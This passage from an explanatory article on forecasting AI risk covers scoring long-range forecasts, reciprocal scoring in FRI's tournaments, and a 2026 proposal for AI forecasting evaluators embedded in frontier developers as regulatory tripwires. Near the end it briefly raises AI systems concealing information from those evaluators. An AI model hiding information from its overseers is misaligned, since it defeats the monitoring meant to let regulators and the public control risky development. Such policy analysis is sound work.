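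Scoring near-term forecasts can show that a person is well calibrated on similar questions. It can also expose a bad model of AI progress, and test scores have already risen sooner than many forecasters expected. But Hadshar notes that there is limited evidence that superforecasters' accuracy extends to technical subjects or long horizons, so skill on near-term questions may not carry over to 2100. Most of the questions from the 2023 study will resolve in 2030, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* leaves open how much the results should affect trust in either side's view of 2100. The two sides also agreed about many near-term developments, and questions they answered similarly can't show which side to trust.

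Scenario forecasts are also harder to score. The 2026 panel expected Americans to report cybercrime losses of $25 billion to the FBI for 2026 if AI progress is slow through 2030, and $31 billion if it is rapid. The FBI will publish its figure long before anyone knows which scenario occurred, and the forecast for the other scenario can never be scored.

Precise wording matters as well. Experts in FRI's survey gave a 50% chance that a major government would restrict the release of an AI system by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count as restricting a release, because Anthropic had already released the models.

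### Rewarding people for predicting each other

FRI's 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring for distant questions. Forecasters gave their own probability and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. The closest predictions scored best, and the organisers could calculate the scores immediately instead of waiting until 2100.

If skilled people who think carefully tend towards the truth, then the best way to predict their answers is to think carefully too. The method gives people a reason to make an effort on a question they will never see resolved. There is also some evidence that people who do well at it forecast the near future more accurately.

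Scoring forecasters on how well they predict a panel's median can't show that the panel is right. Suppose the median is 2% and the true risk is 12%. A forecaster who predicts 2% gets a perfect score, even if they privately believe the risk is 12%. If every panel member has overlooked the same danger, the highest scores go to the forecasters whose predictions are closest to the panel's mistaken median.

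The 2022 results don't settle whether reciprocal scores track accuracy. People with better scores tended to give lower risks. The five highest-scoring experts had a median of 3% for an AI catastrophe by 2100, compared with 12% for all 30 experts. If the score does track accuracy, that is a reason to favour the lower figures. But superforecasters beat experts only at predicting other superforecasters, and the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so they may just know each other's opinions. Five people are also too few to support much of a conclusion about experts.

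### Using a forecast as a tripwire

In June 2026 the economist Jason Abaluck proposed basing regulation on continuously updated forecasts. Under the plan, outlined in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026), an outside agency would run several AI forecasting models inside each frontier developer. These models could read the company's code, training records and research notes, but not change them, and would estimate the probability of specified disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months. If the probability passed a set level, regulators would step in, most naturally by pausing development. Work could resume once the forecast had stayed lower for a fixed period.

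An evaluator with inside access could address one weakness of the panels by taking account of a new test score on the day it appeared, along with unreleased models and planned training runs. Abaluck also wants each forecast to be as precise as a betting contract. In his example, OpenAI releases a future model called GPT-7 without stronger biological safeguards, and the question is whether an incident in which the model played a substantial part kills at least a million people by a given date.

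Every forecast is conditional on the company carrying on as planned. Without that condition, an evaluator that expected the tripwire to cause a pause would forecast a low risk, and the low forecast would prevent the pause.

Abaluck does not claim that AI models can do this yet. By his analysis, the best of them are now about as accurate as the median member of the public and still behind superforecasters, whose less frequent forecasts would be used for now. Before anyone relied on the evaluators, they would have to show that inside information lets them beat public forecasts of release dates, benchmark results and the like. They would also have to predict events closer to the danger, including biosecurity failures short of a disaster and how much an AI model can speed up the training of others. These tests would be worthwhile, but they again score near-term forecasts, and an evaluator could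 predict benchmark results very well without being able to estimate the probability of a million deaths.

Even a good tripwire would sometimes go off by mistake. If random error gives each monthly update a 5% chance of crossing the threshold when the true risk is acceptable, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. Regulators could wait for two high readings in a row, but that would delay their response by a month when the danger is real. They would also struggle to learn from experience, because after a pause the planned development never happens, and nobody finds out whether the alarm was false or the pause prevented a disaster.

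Abaluck suggests combining several risks into one headline figure, perhaps by taking the largest. Taking the largest could understate the total risk. Five independent risks of 0.8% each would stay under a 1% limit, although the chance of at least one disaster would be 3.9%.

Companies and AI systems might hide information from the evaluators. Abaluck proposes heavy penalties for companies that do this, and evaluators of different origins whose identities the companies don't know. He accepts that regulators probably can't prevent all concealment by AI systems, and wants the evaluators to account for it in their forecasts.

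He leaves the tripwire's threshold to separate analysis. A 10% chance of extinction within a year would clearly demand immediate action, but he thinks even a modest risk of extinction could justify a shutdown. The choice of threshold would matter a great deal, because the sceptics and the concerned group in FRI's study ended with estimates more than a hundredfold apart. A limit that one group thought lax could seem to the other like a permanent ban.
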